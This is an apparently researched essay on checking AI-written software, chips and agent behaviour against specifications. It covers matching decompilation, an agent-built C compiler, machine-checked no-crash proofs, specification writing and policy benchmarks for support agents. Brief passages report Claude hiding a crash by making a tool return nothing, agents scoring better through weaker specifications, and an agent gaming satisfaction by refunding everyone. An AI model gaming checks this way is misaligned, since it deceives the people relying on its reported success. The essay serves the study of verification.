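Hobbyists who decompile video games have only the finished game and try to write source code that compiles into it, so that they can find glitches, modify the game or run it on other machines. They treat the machine code as the reference and check their source against it, which is the reverse of normal programming practice.

In matching decompilation, the new source has to compile into exactly the same machine code as the original. Suppose a game contains the selector's two Arm instructions from the first section, ending in `csel w0, w1, w2, ne`. An agent might try these three lines of C:

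| Source | Possible second instruction | Same behaviour? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return s ? a : b;` | `csel w0, w1, w2, ne` | Yes | Yes |
| `return s ? b : a;` | `csel w0, w2, w1, ne` | No | No |
| `return !s ? b : a;` | `csel w0, w2, w1, eq` | Yes | No |

The last line does the right thing but fails, because `eq` tests for the opposite condition with the two values swapped. Matching is therefore stricter than equivalence. It's also much easier to check, because a program can compare two files without a solver.

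*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes how quickly agents took over the reverse engineering of video games. Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website for such projects, says a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. Models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work far quicker, although Encounter still credits guidance, human input and code reviews. In October 2026 Encounter announced that the site would close because AI had "broken" the community side of the work.

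Source code that matches produces the right instructions, but it may still be unreadable. The machine code usually lacks the original names and comments, so source full of meaningless names can match perfectly. The site previously displayed each project's progress, and Encounter complains that this turned into a "hollow numbers game" for people who only wanted to see the number rise.

Versions for other machines are harder to check because their instructions can't match the original's. Encounter calls some of them "half-baked" and "barely-functional". AI-written clones of Microsoft Office and Adobe's products can't be checked by matching instructions either, and Koebler describes them as mostly functional.

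### A C compiler in two weeks

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to his *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, they wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The FORTRAN team had needed two and a half years, though they were working out how to build an optimising compiler and had no good one to compare theirs with.

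Carlini set the goal and chose a few features of the design, such as the general form of the compiler's internal code. The agents decided the rest, including what to work on next. They had no access to the internet. Carlini put most of the human effort into tests and other feedback, because an agent with a poor test will "solve the wrong problem". When the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, Carlini set up automatic tests to block such changes.

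The Linux kernel needed a different kind of test. Each agent had been able to pick its own failing test, but the kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it didn't, the program switched some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. For example, if one file in 1,000 were bad, repeatedly halving the number of possible files would find it in about ten rounds. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Some files failed only in combination with another, so Carlini also had to search for bad pairs.

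GCC helped locate failures, but this was still testing, not equivalence checking. Two correct compilers can produce different instructions, so the test program checked only whether the kernel worked, and running a kernel exercises only part of its code. CompCert's proof, by contrast, covers every program it compiles.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. Even with optimisations on, the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's with them off. It also relied on GCC to compile the part of Linux that starts up x86 processors in an old 16-bit mode, because its own version of that code was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so these shortcomings are probably out of date.

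The experiment left Carlini excited but uneasy. Carlini used to break into companies' products to test their security, and worries that programmers will see tests pass and release software that nobody has verified. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code more positively, as Willison (2026) summarises in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner thinks AI automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

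### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The properties came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a library large numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. The project turned each test into a statement about every input:

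for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally

Claude wrote proofs for 239 fuzz tests in a few weeks, and Rocq, the proof assistant used for CompCert, checked them. Each proof shows that a test runs normally on every allowed input, which according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

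OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, but people have to judge whether the statements are worth proving and whether the models of the processor and of Linux are right. Anthropic published some of this trusted material and invited others to check it.

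When a statement turned out to be false, Claude could change the library. It found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could cause a write past the end of a block of memory. A proof for a repaired library covers only the repaired version. Someone also needs to review the repair, because a patch can stop a crash by removing a feature that people use.

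The proofs don't show that the libraries give the right answers. A library function that worked like the mistyped selector would return b instead of a without crashing. The proofs also cover only the code that the 239 tests can reach. They assume a program that does one thing at a time and contains all of its own code, and OpenNET notes that they leave out misbehaving hardware. The project compiled everything for RISC-V, so the proofs don't automatically apply to machine code for x86 and Arm processors.

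In a few cases the project had a fuller reference. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows the rules of CPython, Python's usual implementation. CPython is an ordinary program, so someone had to write its rules down and could have made mistakes. The project therefore also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on Claude's interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

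Google DeepMind has used agents to prove more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the Signal messaging app's main library, as compiled for Arm processors. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then looked for proofs without help, and a checker accepted a proof only if it established the specification people had approved.

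The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that have to be right. Reading those lines at 200 an hour would take more than three weeks of full-time work.

The human part can also be much smaller. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to write a formal description of one of the company's programming tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real. But they argue that when a model writes the formal description, a successful proof doesn't show that the code is correct, because the description may be wrong.

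### Writing RTL from English documents

An agent that designs a new circuit from a written specification has no existing circuit to match. An engineer supplies the specification, and the agent writes the RTL and revises it until it passes the available checks.

Zang and colleagues describe several systems that work this way. AutoChip compiles the RTL and sends any error messages back to the language model, with instructions to fix only the faulty lines. This catches syntax errors and wires of the wrong width, but the mistyped selector would compile without an error message.

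VerilogCoder also uses simulation. If an output is wrong, VerilogCoder traces the value back through the logic that produced it and describes the fault to the model in words, for example that a signal stayed at 0 on the fifth clock tick. It could find the mistake in the selector, but only with a test that requires the output to equal `a` when `s` is 1.

In a system called VeriAssist, the language model that writes the design also writes the test. It may therefore misread the specification the same way both times, like the two engineers who both mistook A's two requests for one.

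ASPEN, another system in the survey, avoids this problem by doing a narrower job. It improves existing arithmetic circuits through mathematically equivalent rewrites, much as LSS did.

Scores for writing RTL go out of date quickly. Zang and colleagues cite a score of 63% on the VerilogEval benchmark, but that was for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. DVBench, the 2026 benchmark from the section on verification, is a better guide to current agents, though it measures how well they test designs rather than how well they write them. Even the best agent missed at least one planted bug in nearly half of the designs. An agent that checked its own RTL with tests of that quality would probably miss some mistakes, so engineers still need to review the tests and decide when the design is ready.

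### Choosing among layouts

Placing and wiring a chip is safer to automate, because engineers can compare the layout with the netlist. What's left is mostly a question of quality, which software can score. According to Zang and colleagues, the commercial tool DSO.ai from Synopsys searches for good design settings by trying to raise a reward:

R = w₁ × TNS + w₂ × power + w₃ × area

Total negative slack (TNS) adds up the amounts by which signals miss their deadlines, and is 0 if they all arrive in time. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each goal counts, and w₂ and w₃ are negative if less power and less area are better.

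Suppose two layouts both meet their deadlines. One uses 5 watts and 80 square millimetres, and the other uses 4.6 watts and 90 square millimetres:

| Weights | 5 W, 80 mm² | 4.6 W, 90 mm² | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ = −10, w₃ = −0.2 | −66 | −64 | The 4.6 W layout |
| w₂ = −10, w₃ = −0.5 | −90 | −91 | The 5 W layout |

The software can find both layouts, but the choice between them depends on what a watt and a square millimetre are worth to the company.

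Factories also have thousands of rules about the shapes they can print. A program can check a layout against these rules, but many of them are negotiable with customers, according to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). People therefore still decide which violations to accept.

### Why software agents advanced faster

Chip agents have had fewer examples to learn from than coding agents, because programmers have published huge amounts of source code while chip companies keep most of their designs private. At the December 2024 workshop, researchers and engineers complained that design data were scarce and hard to extract even from a company's own files. There are also far fewer hardware designers than software developers. Zang and colleagues add that important facts about a manufacturing process are often in dense tables, which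 AI systems that search documents tend to misread.

But scarce examples can't be the whole explanation, because public Rocq proofs about machine code are rare too, yet Claude wrote 180 million lines of them in a few weeks. Rocq can reject each bad attempt, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. This suggests that quick, exact feedback can make up for a lot of missing data.

Chip agents often don't get such feedback. Chen and colleagues say repeated rounds of wiring, simulation and verification can delay a large design by weeks. Carlini's agents, by contrast, could run a random 1% or 10% of their tests for a quick answer, and worked through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks. Small circuits, like the one AlphaEvolve rewrote, are much quicker to check than whole chips.

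Mistakes in a finished chip are also harder to fix than mistakes in software. Carlini published the compiler with known faults and planned to let Claude keep improving it. Anthropic could patch a library as soon as a proof failed. A chip company that finds a fault after manufacture may need a respin. RTL is as easy to change as other code during design, so the difficulty matters most when someone has to approve the chip for manufacture.

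AlphaEvolve has improved both software and a chip circuit. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve made some of the software used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. Google could measure that gain on machines it already had and go back to the old code if something went wrong, but it had to wait for a new TPU to use the improved circuit.

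## Can a prompt serve as a specification?

Most people who ask an AI agent for software describe what they want in English. If agents turned these requests into programs as reliably as compilers turn C into machine code, English would be the new top layer, and few people would need to read the code below it. Vivek Haldar predicts this in *LLMs are compilers* (LLMs, or large language models, are AI models that write text and code). Haldar notes that when an AI tool gets something wrong, developers already tend to change the prompt until it works or write the code themselves, rather than debug the generated code.

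Dijkstra and Parnas objected to similar ideas long before anyone could try them. Today's critics can also look at what models do with a prompt.

### Are language models compilers?

The most common objection is that compilers are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of asking a model to "add error handling to this function". The model might catch exceptions, return error codes or write to a log, and its choice might differ each time.

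Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable systems from unpredictable parts, and that tests and human review can do the same for generated code. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Isaac Vando rejects the comparison with compilers but agrees that unpredictability isn't the problem. He imagines a compiler that picks registers at random. Its machine code would differ every time, but the programs would still work. Users can also make a model repeat itself, more or less, by turning off the randomness in how it picks words. They would still have to check its code, because the model could misread a prompt the same way every time.

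Vando's own objection is that programming languages have exact meanings and prompts don't. If a program doesn't behave as Java's 892-page specification requires, someone can fix the fault in the Java tools. If a model misinterprets a prompt, there may be no document that defines what the prompt means.

Trail of Bits also argues that compilers preserve a program's meaning and models may not. Its example is a C function:

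```
int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }
```

Three leading models of late 2025 translated this C code into Python as `return n + 1`. Trail of Bits considers this a change of meaning because, when n is the largest possible integer, the result is undefined in C, while Python produces a larger number. But the translation is correct under the refinement rule that compilers follow, because C allows anything in that case, including a larger number. The Python version would be wrong only if the C programmer had relied on one particular compiler's behavior, such as wrapping around to a negative number. The C code doesn't show whether the programmer did, so even exact source code can leave out part of the intent.

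A prompt leaves out far more than a C program does. A C compiler chooses registers and instructions, and the rules of C limit how much these choices can affect the results. A model working from a short prompt also has to decide what happens when the input is empty, who can see the data and what to do after an error. Users notice these choices, though perhaps only when something goes wrong.

Eline adds that developers can't repair a model the way they repair a compiler. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and nobody can reliably find which ones caused a mistake or correct only those. This is a good reason not to treat the model as a compiler, but it matters less if programmers keep the generated code and its tests, because they can then fix the code itself.

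These objections mix up three problems. Suppose a company asks for a program that lists its customers in alphabetical order:

| Problem | Example | Can a checker repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Two runs of the model produce two different sorting methods | There is nothing to repair if both pass the check |
| Missing detail | One program files "de Vries" under D and another files it under V | No, though it can show that the two programs disagree |
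| No guarantee of correctness | The program drops a customer who has the same name as another | Yes, if someone has written down that every customer must appear |

A checker can therefore make an unreliable translator safe to use, which supports Haldar's argument. But the checker needs an exact statement to check against, and the request for an alphabetical list isn't exact.

### From a request to checkable statements

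Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically translating a request into statements a machine can check. These can be tests, assertions that the program checks as it runs, or logical specifications that allow a proof. In some fields, a small specialised language can describe the whole task, and software can generate the program from that description.

Lahiri's main example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. It could also mean removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Models typically write code for the first reading. A user who wants the second can rule out that code with two postconditions, which are statements that must be true when the function finishes:

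```
for n in result: assert original.count(n) == 1
for n in original: assert n in result or original.count(n) > 1
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires the result to include every number that occurs exactly once in the original. The output [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first line because 2 occurs twice in the original.

The two lines still allow more than one answer. They accept [4, 3, 1], which is in a different order, and even [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate. Lahiri offers them only to separate the two readings, which they do, but they also show how easily a short specification can accept an answer that nobody wants.

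Expert reviewers can miss such gaps too. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- The result contains no element twice.

Reviewers rated this specification "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The first condition should also work in reverse, so that every element that appears in both lists is in the result.

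The Trail of Bits essay gives a similar first-hand example. A user's copy of Vendetect, a tool that finds copied code, had crashed, and the user asked Claude for help. Claude rewrote a complicated function, which stopped the crash but left the tool returning no results. The original function had been fine. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's computer couldn't tell apart. A tool that returns nothing can still meet the specification "it no longer crashes".

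### Testing a specification

A specification can be too strict, rejecting correct behaviour, or too weak, accepting incorrect behaviour. In Lahiri's terms, the first fault makes it unsound and the second makes it incomplete.

Both can be tested before anyone writes the program, using inputs with known correct outputs. The specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, the tester changes, or mutates, the correct outputs and counts how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects:

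completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the common elements are [2, 3]. A tester might try these outputs:

| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [1, 2, 3] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
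| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this test. GPT-4's specification rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%, while the corrected one rejects all four, so its completeness is 100%.

The score depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. Lahiri wants them to resemble mistakes that people and models really make. A mutated output may also be acceptable. For example, [3, 2] is wrong only if the order matters.

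A computer can run the Python assertions directly, but not a condition about every possible element. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed testing such conditions symbolically, one input and output at a time. The tests exposed the gap in GPT-4's specification, along with other mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

Models often write specifications that are true but too weak to rule out faulty programs. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, by having it add assertions to correct programs. The model's assertions scored 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty versions of the programs.

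### Asking the user about examples

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities that uses tests to find out what the user meant. One example is a request for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The user wanted exactly two sequences, as in `aa_bb`, but the wording could also include `aa_bb_cc`.

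TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs and several tests, and runs every test on every program. It then asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly:

score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

Suppose there are ten candidate programs:

| Should the function accept this? | Programs that accept it | Programs that reject it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
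| `aa_bb_cc` | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| `aa_bb` | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| An empty string | 0 | 10 | 0 |

TiCoder would ask about `aa_bb_cc` first, because a yes or a no would each eliminate half the programs. The user can also answer "undefined". TiCoder keeps the approved tests to check later versions of the code.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers. According to Lahiri, the share of AI-written code that the programmers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The programmers also found the work less mentally demanding. The group was small and the problems were short, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

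In a larger experiment, a program stood in for the user and answered questions using a correct solution. Within five questions, the accuracy of the generated code rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models and two sets of Python problems. Real users would probably gain less because they don't have a correct solution to consult.

TiCoder also depends on the candidates disagreeing. If all ten programs accept `aa_bb_cc`, that test scores 0, and TiCoder has no reason to ask about it. The same problem arises when the two chip engineers misread a sentence in the same way. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates becomes expensive for large programs.

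Users can also approve an exact statement themselves if it is readable enough. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. The user confirms a formal query that reads much like English, and a verifier checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier accepted correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

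Councilman and colleagues are careful about what this establishes. If the query is accurate but leaves something out, then

programs the user would accept ⊆ programs that meet the query

A prompt may allow programs that the user doesn't want. For example, someone who asks for a file at a certain location may not say who should own it or who may read it. A program that lets everyone read the file could satisfy the prompt even if the user wanted the file to be private.

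An agent can look for such gaps and ask about them. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes an agent that helps developers change an operating system. The agent studies the existing code, asks the developer about missing or conflicting requirements, and goes back to the code after each answer. It writes the specification only once it and the developer agree on what the request means.

Examples remain useful even with a full specification. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) accepts that strong enough logical conditions would make examples unnecessary in theory. In practice, people often find it easier to judge an example than to read the conditions.

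### How well do models write specifications?

A specification written by a model can catch real bugs. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested this on Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects. Models wrote postconditions from the programmers' descriptions of what each method should do. These caught 64 bugs, or one in eight according to Lahiri. For example, several of GPT-4's postconditions exposed a loss of numerical precision in a method that reversed the direction of a line.

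Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from what a program does when it runs, had missed some of these bugs. It can treat a bug as a rule because it analyses only the program's behaviour, whereas the models could compare the code with the description.

The later results are mixed. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The models had to specify which inputs were valid and which outputs were correct. For example, a problem might ask for the first position of 20 in this list, counting from 0:

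```
10, 20, 20, 20, 30
```

The right answer is 1, but a specification that only requires the number at the chosen position to be 20 would also accept 2 and 3.

Codeforces competitors can "hack" each other's programs by finding inputs that break them, which produces a good supply of realistic wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues used these as tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, but it scored 58% with invalid inputs and wrong outputs included. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%.

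(Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri. Other papers do too, so readers have to check which meaning an author has in mind.)

Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. One likely reason is that a program only has to produce one right answer for each input, while a specification has to rule out every wrong one. The models are also better at Python than at Verus, the verification system for Rust programs used for the specifications.

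*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could write a specification and then a program that met it, using 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Across four models, an average of 71.0% of the programs passed verification, but only 44.1% passed and also had a specification that covered the whole requirement. More than a third of the verified programs therefore met a specification that was incomplete according to the automatic scoring.

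Better specifications can make verification harder. When the models first listed everything the request required, their specifications covered more of it. But for one model, Kimi K2.7, the number of verified Rust programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. An agent judged only by its successful proofs could therefore score better by writing weaker specifications.

Repairing the code didn't help much with this problem. After repairs, DeepSeek V3.2 had 60 verified C programs instead of 34, but only 11 of them also had a complete specification, up from 8. With listing and repair combined, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 65.5% of the problems. When people supplied the specifications, it produced verified programs for 91 of the 100 C problems and all 300 of the others.

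It can also be hard to tell what went wrong. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that when a model writes the specification, the program and the proof, a failure could come from any of the three.

### When the specification copies the program

An agent that writes a specification for existing code can also go wrong by following the code instead of the requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models written requirements and 903 C programs that didn't meet them, without telling the models that the programs were faulty. A specification that followed the requirement would make the program fail verification. Each model wrote such a specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

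Many of the other specifications were wrong in ways that also made verification fail, so a failure alone was weak evidence that the program was faulty. The dangerous cases were the faulty programs that passed. GPT-5.5 had 33, and in 27 of them the specification repeated the program's mistake instead of stating the requirement.

One of the correct programs in the study shows how this can happen. It counts the cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows by adding every neighbouring cell. The program uses the formula

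2n(n − 1) + 1

which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification with the same formula, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it also saw the requirement, it described how the diamond grows step by step. This specification was closer to the request, but the verifier couldn't prove that it led to the same formula.

The proof established only that the program calculates the formula written in it. It would also have succeeded if the formula were wrong. This is another form of the Pentium's problem, because the reference and the implementation have the same source.

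Wang and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and newer models would probably do better anyway. But a stronger model doesn't remove the need to write the specification from the request rather than from the code.

### Can a second model check the first?

If people don't have time to read every specification, a model could review them instead. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex review its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

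Two models can also formalise the same text separately, so that a program can compare the results. Maji (2026) did this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* with the rules for who can join a clinical trial. Even when the same small model produced both versions, they agreed on only 59.3% of the documents. A newer pair of models agreed on 34.4%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Maji told one model to follow the text literally and the other to work out what the doctors had meant, so some disagreement was to be expected. Agreement can also mislead. In an earlier version of the test, 50 of 52 documents passed, but the models had hardly any chance to disagree because both received the same list of facts already extracted from the text.

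*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make shared mistakes less likely. It creates two small formal languages for each task, designed so that a model answering in both can't simply reuse the structure of its first answer in the second. A solver then has to prove the two answers equivalent. This is equivalence checking without a trusted reference, since neither answer is known to be right.

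The new method worked better than taking the most common answer. On one problem, 8 of 30 specifications contained the same mistake and only 5 were correct, so a vote would have chosen the mistake. But the method accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks in one benchmark and 9% in another. Between about half and four-fifths of the accepted specifications were correct, depending on the model and the benchmark, because two formal statements can be provably equivalent and still both be wrong.

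### What only the user can settle

In another of Dai and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. ("bca" and "cab" are rotations of "abc".) The description doesn't cover an empty word, so someone has to choose the answer. In one of the two languages, 8 of the model's 10 specifications required "false" in that case, while all 10 in the other language required "true".

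The benchmark's solution gives "true", but that only shows what its author chose. The solver had found the exact question to ask, but a better solver or model couldn't have answered it for a user who wanted the opposite.

Lahiri states that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user wants. Tests and mutated outputs can expose many bad specifications, but someone has to say which outputs are right. Users can do this for a few examples, but it is much harder for a large program. Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Even a fully specified component has to work with databases and libraries that nobody has verified.

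### Will cheap proofs change how people work?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. The main obstacle had been cost. The proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Models could do this work cheaply, and their mistakes wouldn't matter much, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

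Kleppmann's prediction about cost already looks right. Less than a year later, Claude had proved that 123 libraries don't crash under a set of tests. But "exits normally" is a simple specification that suits almost any library. Kleppmann expected the hard part to become specifying what a particular program should do, and thought models could help by translating between English and formal language. He called the chance of losing something in translation "a manageable risk". The 2026 results suggest that this risk is still large, at least when nobody checks the translation.

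Another objection is that people don't know the specification when they start. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, calls a specification "at best a starting hypothesis". Programmers discover the constraints and awkward cases as they build. The article adds that writing code forces people to make design decisions, while reviewing an agent's code rarely does.

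Records of people working with agents fit this view. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) analysed 89 recorded tasks in which users sent between 2 and 27 messages, with a median of 6. Users made many requests only after the agent had met an earlier one. Some users may have known everything they wanted from the start and asked for it in stages, but others replaced a request after learning something new.

The article's remedy is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language for one kind of task. Its author built one for testing how groups of servers handle faults, with words for servers, clients, delays and broken connections, and little else. A model translates an English description into this language, and the compiler rejects scenarios that make no sense, such as one in which a client acts before anyone has chosen it. The resulting scenario is short enough for a person to read as a description of the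 experiment.

Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen that takes this further. Agents translate the English documents that define network formats into a small formal language, and verified software turns the result into a program that reads the format safely. The system has handled 20 standard formats. Languages like this one and SQL work because they cover so little. Someone also has to design each one, which makes sense only for tasks that come up often.

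Kleppmann's forecast and the objection to it are compatible. Kleppmann is writing about how much work a proof takes, while the article is about when people find out what they want. If an agent can redo a proof overnight, users can start building before the specification is finished and change it as they learn.

But someone still has to read each change to the specification, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't speed that up. Proofs will therefore probably spread fastest where requirements are clear and rarely change, as with file formats, encryption and arithmetic. They will help less with, for example, the layout of an app's main screen, which the app's owner may not be able to judge until it exists.

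## Can equivalence checking be extended to goals that have no reference design?

A company might tell an AI agent to "run our customer support well". No program can compare the agent's work with that sentence the way an equivalence checker compares a netlist with RTL. Chip engineers can rely on five conditions that customer support meets only in part:

| Condition | Comparing a netlist with RTL | Running customer support well |
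|---|---|---|
| A reference exists | The RTL | A policy document, past cases and the manager's judgement |
| Its meaning is exact | Yes | Only for some rules |
| Engineers can model the surroundings | Every input is 0 or 1 | Customers can write anything, and their reactions matter |
| A program can do the comparison | Usually | Only for the exact rules |
| The translator doesn't work against the check | Synthesis tools pursue speed, size and power | Training can teach a model to aim at whatever scores it |

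### Which parts of the job have a right answer?

Researchers have built references for a simplified version of customer support. In τ²-bench, a set of test tasks, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent has a written policy and tools to look things up and change the company's database. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), it passes a task only if the database ends in the right state and certain plain-English statements are true.

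*PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the 50 airline tasks into 24 in which the agent must refuse a request and 26 in which it must act. Someone had to work out the right result for each task in advance. RTL specifies the right output for every input, but these results cover only 50 situations, and a company doesn't have the right results for requests it hasn't yet received.

Even a limited reference can expose mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that some of the tools carry out any properly formed command, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures on the airline tasks, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

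Parts of a policy can become exact. *interwhen* (2026) gives the example of a shop that allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original payment source. A language model turns this rule into a function that runs before each cancellation and makes roughly this test:

```
refund_target == order.payment_source
```

The model can also write a formal specification of the rule and prove that the function meets it, though the specification may misstate the policy. A guideline such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" is even harder to specify. The company could measure satisfaction with a survey, but an agent could raise the score by refunding everyone who asked.

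Writing the exact rules doesn't have to take long. *Soteria* (2026) reports spending a few hours on each of three benchmarks, mostly reading the policy and checking the AI's output. The researchers still had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they audited the results.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent followed a policy. *NOMOS* (2026) compared two sets of verdicts on 160 of an agent's actions and found that the two sets agreed half the time, no better than chance. The researchers settled factual disagreements, such as when a customer had booked, by checking the records, but records don't show what a vague rule means.

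### Modelling the customers

Checking the selector requires only the assumption that each of its three inputs is 0 or 1. But a support agent's success depends on facts that it may never see. For example, advice to unplug a router is harmless unless the router also connects a medical alarm.

τ²-bench uses a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this approach. Simulated customers may behave differently from real ones, for example by being more polite or writing more. Automatic scoring may also disagree with real customers about whether the agent solved the problem and how the conversation felt.

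Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate simulation alone doesn't make a system safe, because errors can also arise when it observes, remembers, evaluates or acts. More optimistically, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a program can analyse formally, and cites research in which a learned model's error can be measured.

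### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for extending proofs to such settings comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposed systems have three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

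Equivalence checking is close to a special case of the paper's approach. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave the same way as the C program, and the world model covers only the allowed inputs and what an attacker can do. Other examples, such as household robots and medical diagnosis, need much richer world models.

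Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. An agent tested only on τ²-bench would come near the bottom of each scale:

| Component | What the agent has | Level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A language model that plays the customer | 1 out of 5 |
| Safety specification | A written policy that an AI model interprets | 2 out of 7 |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | 2 out of 10 |

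The specification for the exact refund rule would reach level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. A level 7 specification would capture everything people might want in every situation. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

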